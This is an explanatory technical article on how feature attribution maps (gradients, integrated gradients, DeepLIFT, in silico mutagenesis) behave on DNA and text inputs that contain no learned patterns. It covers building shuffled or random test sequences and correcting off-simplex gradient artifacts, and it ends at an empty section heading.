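# Feature attributions on inputs without learned patterns: what saliency maps show and how to check them

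## What an attribution map claims, and why to test it on inputs without patterns

A feature attribution method scores each part of one input by its importance to a trained model's output. The scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map, when laid out over the input. The map for a photograph is a heat map over the pixels, and the map for a stretch of DNA is usually a row of letters whose heights show their scores. Researchers use these maps to look for the cause of a wrong prediction, and biologists use them to guess which short stretches of the genome a protein binds.

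Demonstrations of attribution methods usually use an input that contains something the model was trained to recognise, such as a bird or a binding site, and the high scores fall on it. When the input contains none of the patterns the model has learned, as with a string of random letters, the method still scores every position, but it is much harder to tell what those scores mean.

### A classifier and its learned pattern

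A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a number for each class it can assign. Training adjusts its weights until those numbers match the labels on a large set of examples. We write x for the input and f(x) for the number the model returns for one class, such as "this protein binds here".

A network computes with numbers, so DNA letters need a numerical form. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard one, called one-hot encoding. Each position becomes four slots, for A, C, G and T, with a 1 in the slot for the letter present and a 0 in the other three. A sequence of 200 letters becomes a table of 800 numbers. The slots for absent letters are also part of the input, and some attribution methods score them too.

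A learned pattern is an arrangement of input features that training has made the model respond to. In DNA models it is usually a motif, a short sequence that a protein binds. The protein GATA1 binds sequences such as GATAA and GATTA, so a motif is more like a set of preferences at each position than one fixed sequence. Motifs are short enough to plant by hand, which makes DNA convenient for testing attributions. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) generated random sequences of 200 letters and planted motifs for GATA1 and a second protein, TAL1, in three quarters of them. They left the last quarter without motifs and trained a network to tell which motifs each sequence held. Because they had planted the motifs, they could compare the attribution scores with the true locations.

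Even in that experiment nobody knows exactly what rule the network learned. A toy model whose rule fits in one line avoids the difficulty. Its pattern is TGACTC. The model slides a six-letter window along the sequence, counts how many letters in each window agree with TGACTC position by position, and keeps the best count, m. It then outputs

f(x) = max(0, m − b)

where b is a threshold, not necessarily a whole number. Take b = 4. A sequence with a complete TGACTC has m = 6 and an output of 2. If the best window is TGACTA, then m = 5 and the output is 1. A best count of four or less gives 0. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, and the sliding window is a simplified version of the convolutional layer with which many DNA models begin.

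### Five ways to compute a map

The *gradient*, which is the saliency map in the strict sense, is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ of the output with respect to each input slot i. It measures how fast the output changes when that slot changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Some authors take its absolute value.

*Gradient × input* multiplies each input value by its gradient, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. With one-hot DNA, every absent letter has xᵢ = 0, so the result is the gradient for the letter that is present, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues point out in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016).

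*Integrated gradients* needs a second input x′, the baseline, which stands for the absence of features. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the real input and the baseline.

*DeepLIFT*, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, also compares the input with a baseline, which they call a reference. It measures how much each internal unit's activation differs between the two, and propagates those differences from the output back to the input in one pass. Its scores also add up to the difference between the two outputs, Σᵢ Cᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), where Cᵢ is the contribution of slot i.

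*In silico mutagenesis* changes one letter at a time to each of the three alternatives, reruns the model, and records the change in the output, so it uses no derivatives.

On the sequence GCATGACTCAGG, with b = 4 and an output of 2, all five methods give zero to the letters outside TGACTC. Inside it they give the following scores, with an all-zero baseline where the method needs one.

| Method | Score of each letter in TGACTC | Sum over the six letters |
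|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 1/3 | 2 |
| In silico mutagenesis | a loss of 1 for any substitution | 6 |

The thirds come from the threshold. On the path from the baseline to the real sequence, the best count rises as 6α, so the output stays at zero for the first two thirds and the gradient is 1 only over the last third. Gradient × input uses only the gradient at the real sequence, so it credits the letters with a total of 6, although the model subtracts 4 from the count. Shrikumar and colleagues give a starker example, a single ReLU with a threshold of 10. When its input rises just above 10, the output is barely above zero, but gradient × input jumps from 0 to a little over 10.

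Nagai and colleagues separate methods that probe local sensitivity from methods that estimate additive contributions. Gradients and in silico mutagenesis describe how the output would change if the input changed, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide an existing difference in output among the input features. The two kinds of method can give very different results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1. By then the curve has flattened and the gradient is only about 0.034, so a gradient map would show the one feature responsible for the whole output as nearly irrelevant. Mutagenesis can also miss important features. If a sequence contains two complete copies of TGACTC, no single substitution changes the toy model's output, because the other copy keeps the best count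 at 6. The mutagenesis map is then zero everywhere, even though the sequence contains the pattern twice.

One weakness of contribution methods is that their results depend on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients splits the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) and gives all of it to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0). They consider both answers correct, each for its own comparison. For DNA, an all-zero baseline does not represent a sequence, and Shrikumar and colleagues obtained sensible results using either the average letter frequencies of the background or shuffled copies of the original sequence.

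### Three questions that one map seems to settle

Readers tend to take a single map as the answer to three different questions:

1. Which parts of this input produced this output?
2. What would the model respond to if it were present?
3. What does the model rely on over its normal inputs?

For GCATGACTCAGG, the answer to the first two questions is TGACTC, and if the model's normal inputs also contain that motif, TGACTC is the answer to the last question too. The usual demonstrations use inputs that contain the pattern, so every question has the same answer and we can't tell which one a map answers, even if it looks right.

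Only the question of what produced this output is about this particular input. Nagai and colleagues stress that an attribution map is specific to one sequence. Learning what a model relies on in general takes many sequences or direct intervention. An experimenter can remove a feature to see whether it is necessary for the output, or insert it into many random sequences to see whether it is enough by itself.

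The question of what the model *would* respond to concerns letters that are not in the input. The gradient covers those letters too, but it describes small steps towards mixtures, such as nine tenths A and one tenth C. DNA has no such mixed letters, and the model was not trained on them. Nagai and colleagues name this as a source of noise in the maps.

If a sequence contains no TGACTC, a complete TGACTC cannot have produced the output. The model would still respond to TGACTC if someone inserted it. What the model relies on over its normal inputs is also unchanged, because that depends only on the model and those inputs. The three answers therefore differ for this sequence, and one row of scores cannot give them all.

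Unlike the toy model, real models can respond strongly to an input that contains no pattern. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, trained classifiers to recognise the binding sites of individual proteins and then gave them uniformly random sequences. For the protein CTCF, the average output was lower on random sequences (0.303) than on real binding sites (0.797), as one would hope. It was higher on random sequences than on real sites for both SP1 (0.946 against 0.917) and TBP (0.983 against 0.745).

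The TBP and SP1 classifiers were accurate on their ordinary test data, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Han and Kim's explanation is that these two tasks hardly require the motif. A simple classifier that uses only short combinations of letters came within about 0.1 of the full network's score on both tasks, but fell 0.319 short on CTCF (scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Their explanation seems right about what the models rely on, but it may not fully account for the 0.983. Uniformly random letters differ from genomic DNA in many ways, and a network's output on them partly reflects how it extrapolates. Either way, if the model returns 0.98 for random letters and something lower for the baseline, the scores from integrated gradients or DeepLIFT cannot all be zero, because they have to add up to the difference between those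 two outputs.

### Two expectations, and why both fail

An attribution map of random letters can highlight some of them even though there is no pattern to find, and it may not spell out the learned pattern even though that is all the model has to go on. For example, a chance window such as TGACTA raises the toy model's best count above a threshold of 4, so the model responds to it. With the threshold at 5.5, the same window leaves the output and every gradient at zero. At any threshold, a method that scores only the letters present would leave out the missing C.

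Trained networks show the first effect too. Shrikumar and colleagues point to a CAGTTG that occurs by chance in one of the sequences with planted motifs, one letter away from the CAGATG that TAL1 binds. They found that gradient × input can give such weak matches unduly high scores, and they traced the problem to the jump at the threshold. The sequence also contained both real motifs, so the example doesn't directly test pattern-free inputs, but the same arithmetic applies when an input contains only a partial match.

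### What a sanity check can establish

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet.

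Plausibility is a poor guide to whether an attribution map is correct. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several attribution methods' maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no classifier or training data. The edge detector's pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps, and the edges often fell on the object that gave the image its label, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as an explanation. Yet nearly half of the 3,575 genomics papers surveyed in *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) relied on judging by eye.

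Adebayo and colleagues proposed looking instead for invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't alter a method's maps. If a map stays the same under a change that should matter for the task, such as replacing the trained weights with random ones, the method is unfit for that task. They called these tests sanity checks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

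Such a check tests only a necessary condition, so failing it can rule a method out for some purpose, but passing it does not establish that the method is faithful. For example, a method that printed the first thousand weights of the network as a heat map would change whenever the weights changed, but would explain nothing. The result may also depend on how the check is set up. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the original tests but passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used tasks designed to remove confounding factors. The underlying obstacle, according to the same paper, is that in general nobody knows what the correct map is.

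A pattern-free input avoids part of that obstacle. The correct map may still be unknown, but a complete pattern can't be the cause of a high score. The score must come from a partial match, the overall mix of letters, or an artifact of the method. If a method's scores on such inputs are as high as its scores on real motifs, a high score alone is not evidence of a motif.

All this assumes that the input doesn't contain the pattern, but a random sequence may contain it. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect GATA and CAGATG occurring together in otherwise random sequences. Most of its mistakes were on sequences where one of the two had appeared in the background by chance.

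## Building inputs that contain none of the learned patterns

We can calculate how often a short pattern will appear by chance in random letters, and therefore how close to pattern-free an input can get.

### How often a pattern appears by chance

A random sequence of 200 letters, each A, C, G or T with probability 1/4, has 195 six-letter windows on one strand. Each window matches the toy model's pattern, TGACTC, with probability 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096, so the expected number of exact matches is 195/4,096, or about 0.05. Partial matches are more common. Eighteen words differ from TGACTC at one position (six positions, three wrong letters at each) and 135 differ at two, so the expected number of windows is 195 × 19/4,096 ≈ 0.9 with at least five letters right and 195 × 154/4,096 ≈ 7.3 with at least four. A ten-letter pattern has 191 windows and about a million possible words, so the expected number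 of exact matches is about 0.0002.

| Wrong letters allowed | Expected windows, TGACTC | Expected windows, ten-letter pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.006 |
| up to 2 | 7.3 | 0.08 |
| up to 3 | 33 | 0.7 |
| up to 4 | 91 | 3.8 |

Fewer than one random sequence in twenty contains a complete TGACTC, so an experimenter can discard those and lose little. Discarding every sequence with five or more letters right would remove about 60% of them. Discarding those with four or more would leave fewer than one in a thousand, and these would be unusual for random DNA. Complete copies of a longer pattern are rarer, but windows with six of its ten letters right still occur nearly four times per sequence. If the model responds to the pattern on either strand, the expected number of matches doubles. In practice, we can screen out complete patterns but can hardly avoid partial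 matches. With its threshold at 4, the toy model gives a positive output on roughly 60% of random sequences, and nearly all of these lack a complete TGACTC.

The expected number of exact matches also depends on the mix of letters. Han and Kim measured about 58% G and C around SP1 and TBP binding sites. At that level, a six-letter pattern made only of G and C has 0.12 expected exact matches instead of 0.05.

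### Random letters and shuffled sequences

Uniform random letters are the simplest choice. They carry no information about composition or order, and the table above applies to them exactly. Whether they are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on, depends on the training set. Shrikumar and colleagues trained their network on motifs planted in random background, so a random sequence was an ordinary input for it. The same is largely true of the models in Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), *Global importance analysis*, which were trained on synthetic RNA sequences designed to cover every possible nine-letter word. Uniform letters are less like the training data of a model trained on a genome, because they lack the unequal letter frequencies, dependencies between neighbouring letters and long repeats of genomic DNA.

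Random DNA can also be biologically active. In *De novo promoters emerge more readily from random DNA*, Fuqua and Wagner (2026) inserted random 150-letter sequences into the bacterium *E. coli*. Among those with 45 to 55% A and T, about 13% worked as promoters, the stretches of DNA that start transcription. In a scan with 102 models of bacterial binding sites, the average model predicted a site in about 26% of the random sequences and 16% of the genomic ones. The genomic sequences were a little shorter, but length alone would not explain the gap. Random DNA can therefore contain more accidental sites than real DNA does, perhaps because evolution has removed some of them from the genome. Models of human binding sites may behave differently.

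Drawing letters at their overall frequencies in the training data removes the crudest difference between random sequences and real DNA. Koo and colleagues used a more detailed *profile* model, which draws each letter from the average frequencies at its position. This keeps biases tied to location, such as a GC-rich centre, and averages out motifs whose position varies between sequences. Each letter is still drawn independently of its neighbours, so the sequences remain out of distribution in how often letter pairs and longer words occur.

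A dinucleotide shuffle rearranges a real sequence while keeping the exact count of every pair of adjacent letters, as well as of each letter. Keeping the pairs matters in mammalian genomes, where C followed by G is much rarer than the frequencies of C and G would suggest. *uShuffle* (Jiang, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) describes the standard method, which goes back to Altschul and Erickson in 1985. The method represents the sequence as a graph, with a point for each distinct letter and an arrow for each adjacent pair. Any route that starts at the sequence's first letter, ends at its last and uses every arrow once spells out a sequence with the same pair counts. To make all such routes equally likely, the algorithm first randomly chooses the last arrow the route will take out of each letter before the end point, making sure that these arrows lead to the end point. It then puts the remaining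 arrows in random order and follows the route. Swapping letters at random would keep only the letter counts, and sampling from a Markov chain (drawing each letter according to the one before it) keeps the pair counts only on average.

Our example sequence GCATGACTCAGG has many dinucleotide shuffles. One is GACATCTGGCAG, whose best window matches TGACTC at three positions. Another is GGACTCATGCAG, which still contains GACTC, five of the pattern's six letters. Both are valid shuffles, but with a threshold of 4, the toy model outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

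Preserving longer words makes a shuffle more realistic, but once the words are as long as the pattern, the shuffle preserves the pattern too. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) used shuffles that preserve the exact count of every six-letter word, which would keep every copy of TGACTC. This suited their purpose of measuring how much large pretrained DNA models depend on the order of such words. Across 57 classification tasks, the shuffle lowered accuracy by an average of 0.143 for NTv3 and only 0.024 for DNABERT-2, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. For a pattern-free input, the preserved words have to be much shorter than the pattern. Even preserving five-letter words would guarantee a match at five of six positions for each TGACTC in the original.

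Shuffling the whole sequence also spreads a GC-rich region evenly over its length. *BiasAway* (Khan, Riudavets Puig and colleagues, 2020) can instead shuffle within a sliding window, by default 100 letters wide, which preserves local composition. It can also select real genomic sequences whose GC content is within 1% of the originals. Real sequences are the least out-of-distribution of these choices, but they may contain real motifs, including uncatalogued ones.

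All the composition-matched inputs still contain a learned pattern if the model has learned to use composition. Han and Kim tested their classifiers on dinucleotide-shuffled binding-site sequences and on real sequences that the protein does not bind. The shuffled sequences scored higher for all five proteins, by 0.238 for CTCF and by as much as 0.724 for TBP. Composition is the natural explanation, but extrapolation may again contribute, because the classifier for the protein MAX averaged 0.861 on uniform random letters, which do not keep the composition of its binding sites. Comparing scores on uniform random letters with scores on shuffled sequences helps to distinguish the two explanations.

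### Scanning for accidental patterns

Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2021), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, built a scan into the way they generate test sequences. They wanted simulated DNA with known motifs in realistic places, for comparing attribution methods, and they proceeded as follows:

1. Run a motif discovery program on real sequences with and without the activity of interest, to find motifs that are more common in the active ones.
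2. Locate every instance of those motifs in both sets.
3. Dinucleotide-shuffle the active sequences, which scrambles any motifs the discovery program missed. Shuffled active sequences also serve as background for the inactive set, so that the two sets don't differ in GC content.
4. Put the known motif instances back at their original positions.
5. Scan the finished sequences again, to find motifs that the shuffle has created by accident.

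To make a pattern-free input, one can skip the fourth step and discard any sequence in which the last scan finds a motif. Changing a letter inside the accidental motif also works, but the edited sequence needs another scan because the new letter may complete a different motif. Scanning programs compare each window of the sequence with a table of letter preferences and report windows that score above a cutoff, so a higher cutoff leaves more partial matches in the input.

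A scan finds only the patterns on its list. Shuffling breaks up long patterns whether or not anyone suspects them, but it can also create new ones, and the scan will miss any that aren't on the list. Discarding every sequence on which the model's output is high, in order to exclude these missed patterns, would also remove the strongest responses to sequences with no complete pattern. The experiment is meant to measure those responses.

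### Zeros and masks

An all-zero input contains no letters, so it has no partial matches to the learned patterns. It is a convenient baseline but a poor test input for some methods. Gradient × input multiplies every gradient by zero, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, which is also zero, so both return an empty map for any model. The all-zero input is also clearly out of distribution, since every real sequence has exactly one 1 at each position. An input filled with average letter frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T at 40% GC) has the right composition, but no real sequence contains fractional values. Prakash and colleagues found that fractional inputs halfway between two real sequences can push a model's output outside the range between its outputs for those sequences.

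Masking replaces every letter with N, the symbol for an unknown base. Masked and random sequences can give very different outputs, even though neither is built to contain a motif. Han and Kim's GATA1 classifier averaged 0.060 on fully masked inputs and 0.718 on random letters, and their MAX classifier averaged 0.032 and 0.861. The CTCF classifier instead averaged higher on masked inputs, at 0.596, about twice its average on random letters. Masking can also change how the model divides up the input. DNABERT-2 reads DNA in chunks of several letters, and Han and Kim counted about 112 chunks in a random 512-letter sequence but 514 in a fully masked one. Neither input is a neutral baseline, and a result obtained with one may not hold for the other.

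### Noise images and random text

The usual pattern-free image is white noise, in which every pixel gets an independent random value. Such an image almost certainly contains no recognisable bird, but it does contain rough matches to the edges, colours and textures a few pixels wide that an image classifier also responds to. White noise is OOD mainly because neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other. Averaging over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels reduces the noise to an eighth of its original standard deviation, so it looks almost flat grey at a coarse scale, while photographs keep most of their variation. The closest image equivalent of a dinucleotide shuffle keeps the strength of each spatial frequency in a real photograph and randomises its phase, which destroys objects and sharp outlines but preserves the overall smoothness. Images have no equivalent of a motif scanner, so nobody can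 certify that the result is free of everything the classifier has learned.

In text, a single word can be a learned pattern, so random tokens may still contain some. Suppose a sentiment classifier has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 1,000 carry some sentiment. A string of 100 random tokens will contain more than three of those on average. Random tokens remove grammar and longer phrases, but this also makes the input very unlike ordinary text. Researchers therefore more often start from a real sentence and remove the words that matter by deleting them, replacing them with a MASK or "unknown" token, or setting the model to ignore those positions.

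### What the model does where it has no data

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that inputs altered in these ways give explanations a different meaning from the one people expect. They start from an objection by Hooker and colleagues that when removing features lowers a model's confidence, the drop may come from the lost information or from the strangeness of the new input. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak, because for one particular trained model the cause is clear. The experimenter replaced the features, and the prediction changed as a result.

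Their own argument is that feature attributions can partly reflect things nobody meant to explain. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose we train a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then measure a word's importance by replacing it with MASK. Every importance score now depends on the model's output for MASK, but MASK never appeared in the training data, so nothing in the data determined that output. It depends largely on the *model prior*, meaning tendencies that come from the architecture and training settings, and on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples.

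The argument applies directly to random letters given to a genome-trained model. It weakens the inference that whatever the resulting map highlights is something the model learned, though the map may still accurately describe the model's computation.

Training the model several times with different seeds shows which responses persist across runs, and using many inputs averages out the chance patterns in any one of them. Han and Kim's results suggest that a few seeds may not be enough, even on real DNA. They measured how well integrated gradients found the known GATA1 motif, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first three training runs gave 0.491, 0.482 and 0.487, but the next two gave 0.316 and 0.271, while accuracy on validation data hardly changed. I expect more variation on inputs further from the training data.

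Neither precaution removes the model prior. Ten runs of the same architecture may all respond to random letters in the same way for reasons unrelated to the data. Hase and colleagues therefore propose adding, for each training example, a copy with the same label and most of its tokens removed, so that such inputs are no longer new to the model. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and raised accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. Classifiers trained for one task in *DART-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for DNA language models, get similar exposure because they learn to tell real regulatory DNA from dinucleotide-shuffled copies. Retraining doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained, because it produces a different model.

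### Replacing text without making it strange

For an existing model, the choice of replacement matters. Hase and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with ten seeds each on two datasets, removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, and used the drop in accuracy to estimate how OOD the inputs had become. Accuracy fell least when they used the MASK token or made the model ignore the removed positions. Replacing tokens with a vector of zeros was up to 10.45 points worse, and averaging over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse. Since plausible words should make the inputs the least OOD, the drop in accuracy probably also reflects something else. A likely explanation is that a plausible substitute can be evidence for the wrong answer.

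Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured strangeness more directly, by how improbable a model finds the text. They computed this for 200 original sentences and counted an altered sentence as OOD if it was less probable than 99% of them. They altered film-review sentences by replacing between 10 and 50% of the tokens, chosen with an attribution method. For a version of Google's Gemma-2b trained to follow instructions, the shares of OOD sentences under three attribution methods were:

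| Replacement | Share counted as OOD |
|---|---|
| "Unknown" token | 97–100% |
| MASK token | 93–99% |
| Model ignores the positions | 63–81% |
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Text generated by a second model | 1–11% |

The generated replacements came from a second language model, the editor, which had learned to fill in masked words so that the sentence fits a given label. The result is a *counterfactual*, a fluent sentence close to the original that should lead to a different prediction. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh repeated the measurement with a Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the reviews, at most 2.3% of sentences counted as OOD, whichever replacement was used. They point out that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unusual style, so the low rate may only reflect this reduced sensitivity.

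Counterfactuals are fluent, but they still contain learned patterns. An editor that turns a positive review into a negative one replaces evidence for "positive" with evidence for "negative". That is fine for testing whether the removed words mattered. To see how a model responds to no evidence, an experimenter would need an editor that aims for neutral text, and would have to check that the result is neutral. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may flip the prediction by using the same shortcuts as the model under study.

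### Choosing and documenting the inputs

For a DNA model, the following procedure covers most of these problems.

1. List the patterns you suspect, with their lengths, and work out how many complete and partial matches to expect by chance on both strands.
2. Use at least two kinds of input, normally uniform random letters and dinucleotide shuffles of real sequences. If the model responds only to the shuffles, suspect composition. If it responds only to the uniform letters, suspect that they are too unlike its training data. Zhou and colleagues also recommend testing GC-rich and AT-rich sequences separately.
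3. Generate many inputs of each kind. Koo and colleagues used 1,000. Record the software and the random seed, or derive the seed from the input as in *DART-Eval*, where a hash of each region's genomic coordinates seeds its shuffle, so that anyone can recreate the same sequence.
4. Scan for accidental patterns, and report the cutoff, the number of sequences removed and the best partial match left in each remaining one.
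5. Compare the finished inputs with the training data in length, GC content and pair frequencies. Khan and colleagues' tool produces these comparisons automatically.
6. Before computing any map, record the model's output on every input and on a fully masked sequence, for each training seed you have. If there is only one trained model, limit the conclusions to that model.

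## Choosing an attribution method and removing its artifacts

Some scores in a map don't reflect how the model responds to the sequence. Training leaves parts of the learned function undetermined, and those parts affect the gradients. Baselines and interpolation paths add other artifacts. Around a strong motif these artifacts are a minor problem, but on a pattern-free input they can be the highest scores in the map.

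### Which output to explain

Every attribution method explains a single number, and the choice of number affects the map. A classifier usually computes an unbounded score, the logit, and converts it to a probability p between 0 and 1. The slope of this conversion is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.017 at p = 0.983, the average output of Han and Kim's TBP classifier on random letters. For the same slope in the logit, a gradient map of the probability would be fifteen times fainter at p = 0.983 than at p = 0.5. Prakash and colleagues avoided this by explaining the logit. Some models predict a whole profile along the sequence, which the experimenter must first reduce to one number, and Nagai and colleagues warn that how this is done can strongly affect the scores. Maps of pattern-free inputs and of the real sequences compared with them need to explain the same number.

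### Gradients that point off the simplex

In one-hot encoding, the four values at each position are the coordinates of a point, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for A. They always add up to 1, so the four letters are the corners of a simplex, a flat region in four-dimensional space. Points between the corners represent mixtures of letters, and points off the simplex, such as (1, 1, 0, 0), don't represent anything.

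A network still returns a value for all of these points. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) point out in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* that the data do not determine how the function behaves off the simplex. Held-out test sequences also lie on the simplex, so a network can behave arbitrarily off it and still score well.

To see the effect on a map, suppose we add to the toy model the term 0.5 × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) for the third position of the sequence. The bracket is zero for every DNA sequence, so no prediction changes and no experiment with real sequences could distinguish the two models. The gradient, however, rises by 0.5 for all four letters at that position. On GACATCTGGCAG, where the original model outputs 0 and has a gradient of zero everywhere, gradient × input now gives the C in third place a score of 0.5.

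Majdandzic and colleagues remove this part of the gradient by projection. Let G be the gradient at one position, with one entry per letter. The direction perpendicular to the simplex is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), and the part of G that points along it is

(G · n) n = μ(1, 1, 1, 1), where μ = ¼(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T).

Subtracting that part leaves

G_corrected = (G_A − μ, G_C − μ, G_G − μ, G_T − μ).

At each position, the correction subtracts the mean gradient across the four nucleotides, or across the twenty amino acids for proteins. This takes one line of code.

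If the gradient at a position is (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6) for A, C, G and T, its mean is 0.75, and subtracting the mean gives a corrected gradient of (0.15, −0.05, 0.05, −0.15). If the sequence has an A there, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.15. If it has a T, the score falls from 0.6 to −0.15, so a letter that seemed helpful is actually the worst of the four. The angle α between the gradient and the simplex is given by sin α = |G · n| / ‖G‖, where G is the gradient, ‖G‖ is its length and n is the unit vector perpendicular to the simplex. In this example, sin α is 1.5 / 1.517 ≈ 0.989 and α is about 82°, so nearly all of the original gradient pointed off the simplex.

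The angle shows how much of the raw gradient doesn't affect the choice between letters, whatever the reason, so a large angle doesn't always mean that the function is erratic. If a model adds 1 for a T and nothing for other letters, its gradient is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the angle is 30°. If it instead subtracts 1 for every letter except T and adds 1 to its constant term, it makes the same predictions, but its gradient is (−1, −1, −1, 0) and the angle is 60°. The corrected gradient is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75) in both cases.

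### How much the correction helps

To test the correction, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted motifs in them. Positive sequences contained three to five core motifs, taken from a set belonging to five proteins. The motifs in negative sequences came from a pool of these core motifs and 100 background motifs. They trained four convolutional networks to tell positive from negative sequences, using a shallow and a deep design, each with either a ReLU or an exponential function in the first layer. They trained each network 50 times from different random initial weights.

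For the deep ReLU network, the share of positions in a map with large angles was:

| Angle to the simplex | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| above 30° | about 20–40% |
| above 45° | about 10–20% |
| above 60° | about 5–15% |

Networks trained on real protein-binding data had similar shares. The planted motifs cover only a minority of each synthetic sequence, so many of these positions must be random background, the same material that makes up a pattern-free input. Larger random initial weights also produced larger off-simplex gradients, which is expected if training leaves some of the initial randomness in place.

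The correction improved agreement with the planted motifs for plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with added noise, which moves the copies off the simplex. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over several baselines. Majdandzic and colleagues used three measures of agreement. One was the cosine similarity between the full map and a ground truth whose entries sum to zero at each position. Removing the mean shortens the gradient without changing its dot product with such a ground truth, so any positive similarity has to rise. The other two measures use only the letter present at each position and test whether motif positions outscore background positions, so their improvement is better evidence that the correction works.

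For real data, where nobody knows the correct map, they used the average map of 50 networks as a stand-in, and single maps moved closer to it after correction. But averaging also cancels much of the maps' random off-simplex part, so removing that part from one map brings it closer to the average almost automatically. For three of their real-data tasks, they picked the example maps partly for how convincing the corrected versions looked, so a typical improvement is probably smaller than in those examples.

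The correction may change an individual map only subtly, even where the angle is large, because many large angles occur at positions with low scores. The biggest changes come where all four gradients have the same sign. The correction removes only off-simplex noise, and the researchers say it is not a "magic bullet". They still recommend always applying it, since they rarely saw a map look worse afterwards.

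### What mutagenesis avoids

In silico mutagenesis runs the model only on complete sequences, never off the simplex, so it needs no correction. In the toy model, for example, the extra term contributes zero before and after every substitution.

The corrected gradient is an estimate of the mutagenesis result. In *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) start from a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent. Replacing an A with a C then changes the output by about G_C − G_A. For the gradient (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6), the estimated losses are 0.2 for C, 0.1 for G and 0.3 for T. The average over all four letters, with a loss of zero for keeping the A, is 0.15, which is the corrected score, whereas the raw score of 0.9 can't be interpreted as an average loss.

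Sasse and colleagues tested the approximation on a network that predicts DNA accessibility in 81 cell types. On 9,158 held-out regions, the approximate and exact maps had an average correlation of 0.7. For 1,000 sequences of 1,000 letters each, exact mutagenesis took about 40 minutes and the approximation took 11 seconds. Agreement rose to 0.85 early in training and fell back to 0.71 by the time the network was most accurate, perhaps because the network had begun to learn nonlinear effects, which a linear approximation misses.

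The correlation may be lower on pattern-free inputs. Sasse and colleagues found that the poorly matched maps came mostly from regions with low predicted accessibility, although the relationship was weak. Many random sequences would probably also have low predicted accessibility. They also found that exact mutagenesis maps from two training runs of the same network correlated at only 0.58 on average. They conclude that the approximation is good enough for most purposes, since it differs less from the exact map than exact maps from two training runs differ from each other. An exact map therefore describes one trained network and may not match the map from another training run.

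Mutagenesis and corrected gradients give scores on different scales. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies changes to a model's parameters that leave every prediction unchanged, which physicists call gauge freedoms. One way to remove them is to make the scores at each position sum to zero, as the gradient correction does. Another is to set the letter present to zero and record every other letter as a change from it, as raw mutagenesis results do. With an A present, the scores at the example position are (0.15, −0.05, 0.05, −0.15) on the zero-sum scale and (0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3) on the mutagenesis scale. Differences between letters are the same on both, but a plot of only the letters present would be blank on the mutagenesis scale because their scores are all zero. Researchers therefore usually subtract each position's mean from mutagenesis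 results too before plotting them.

### Baselines and the path between them

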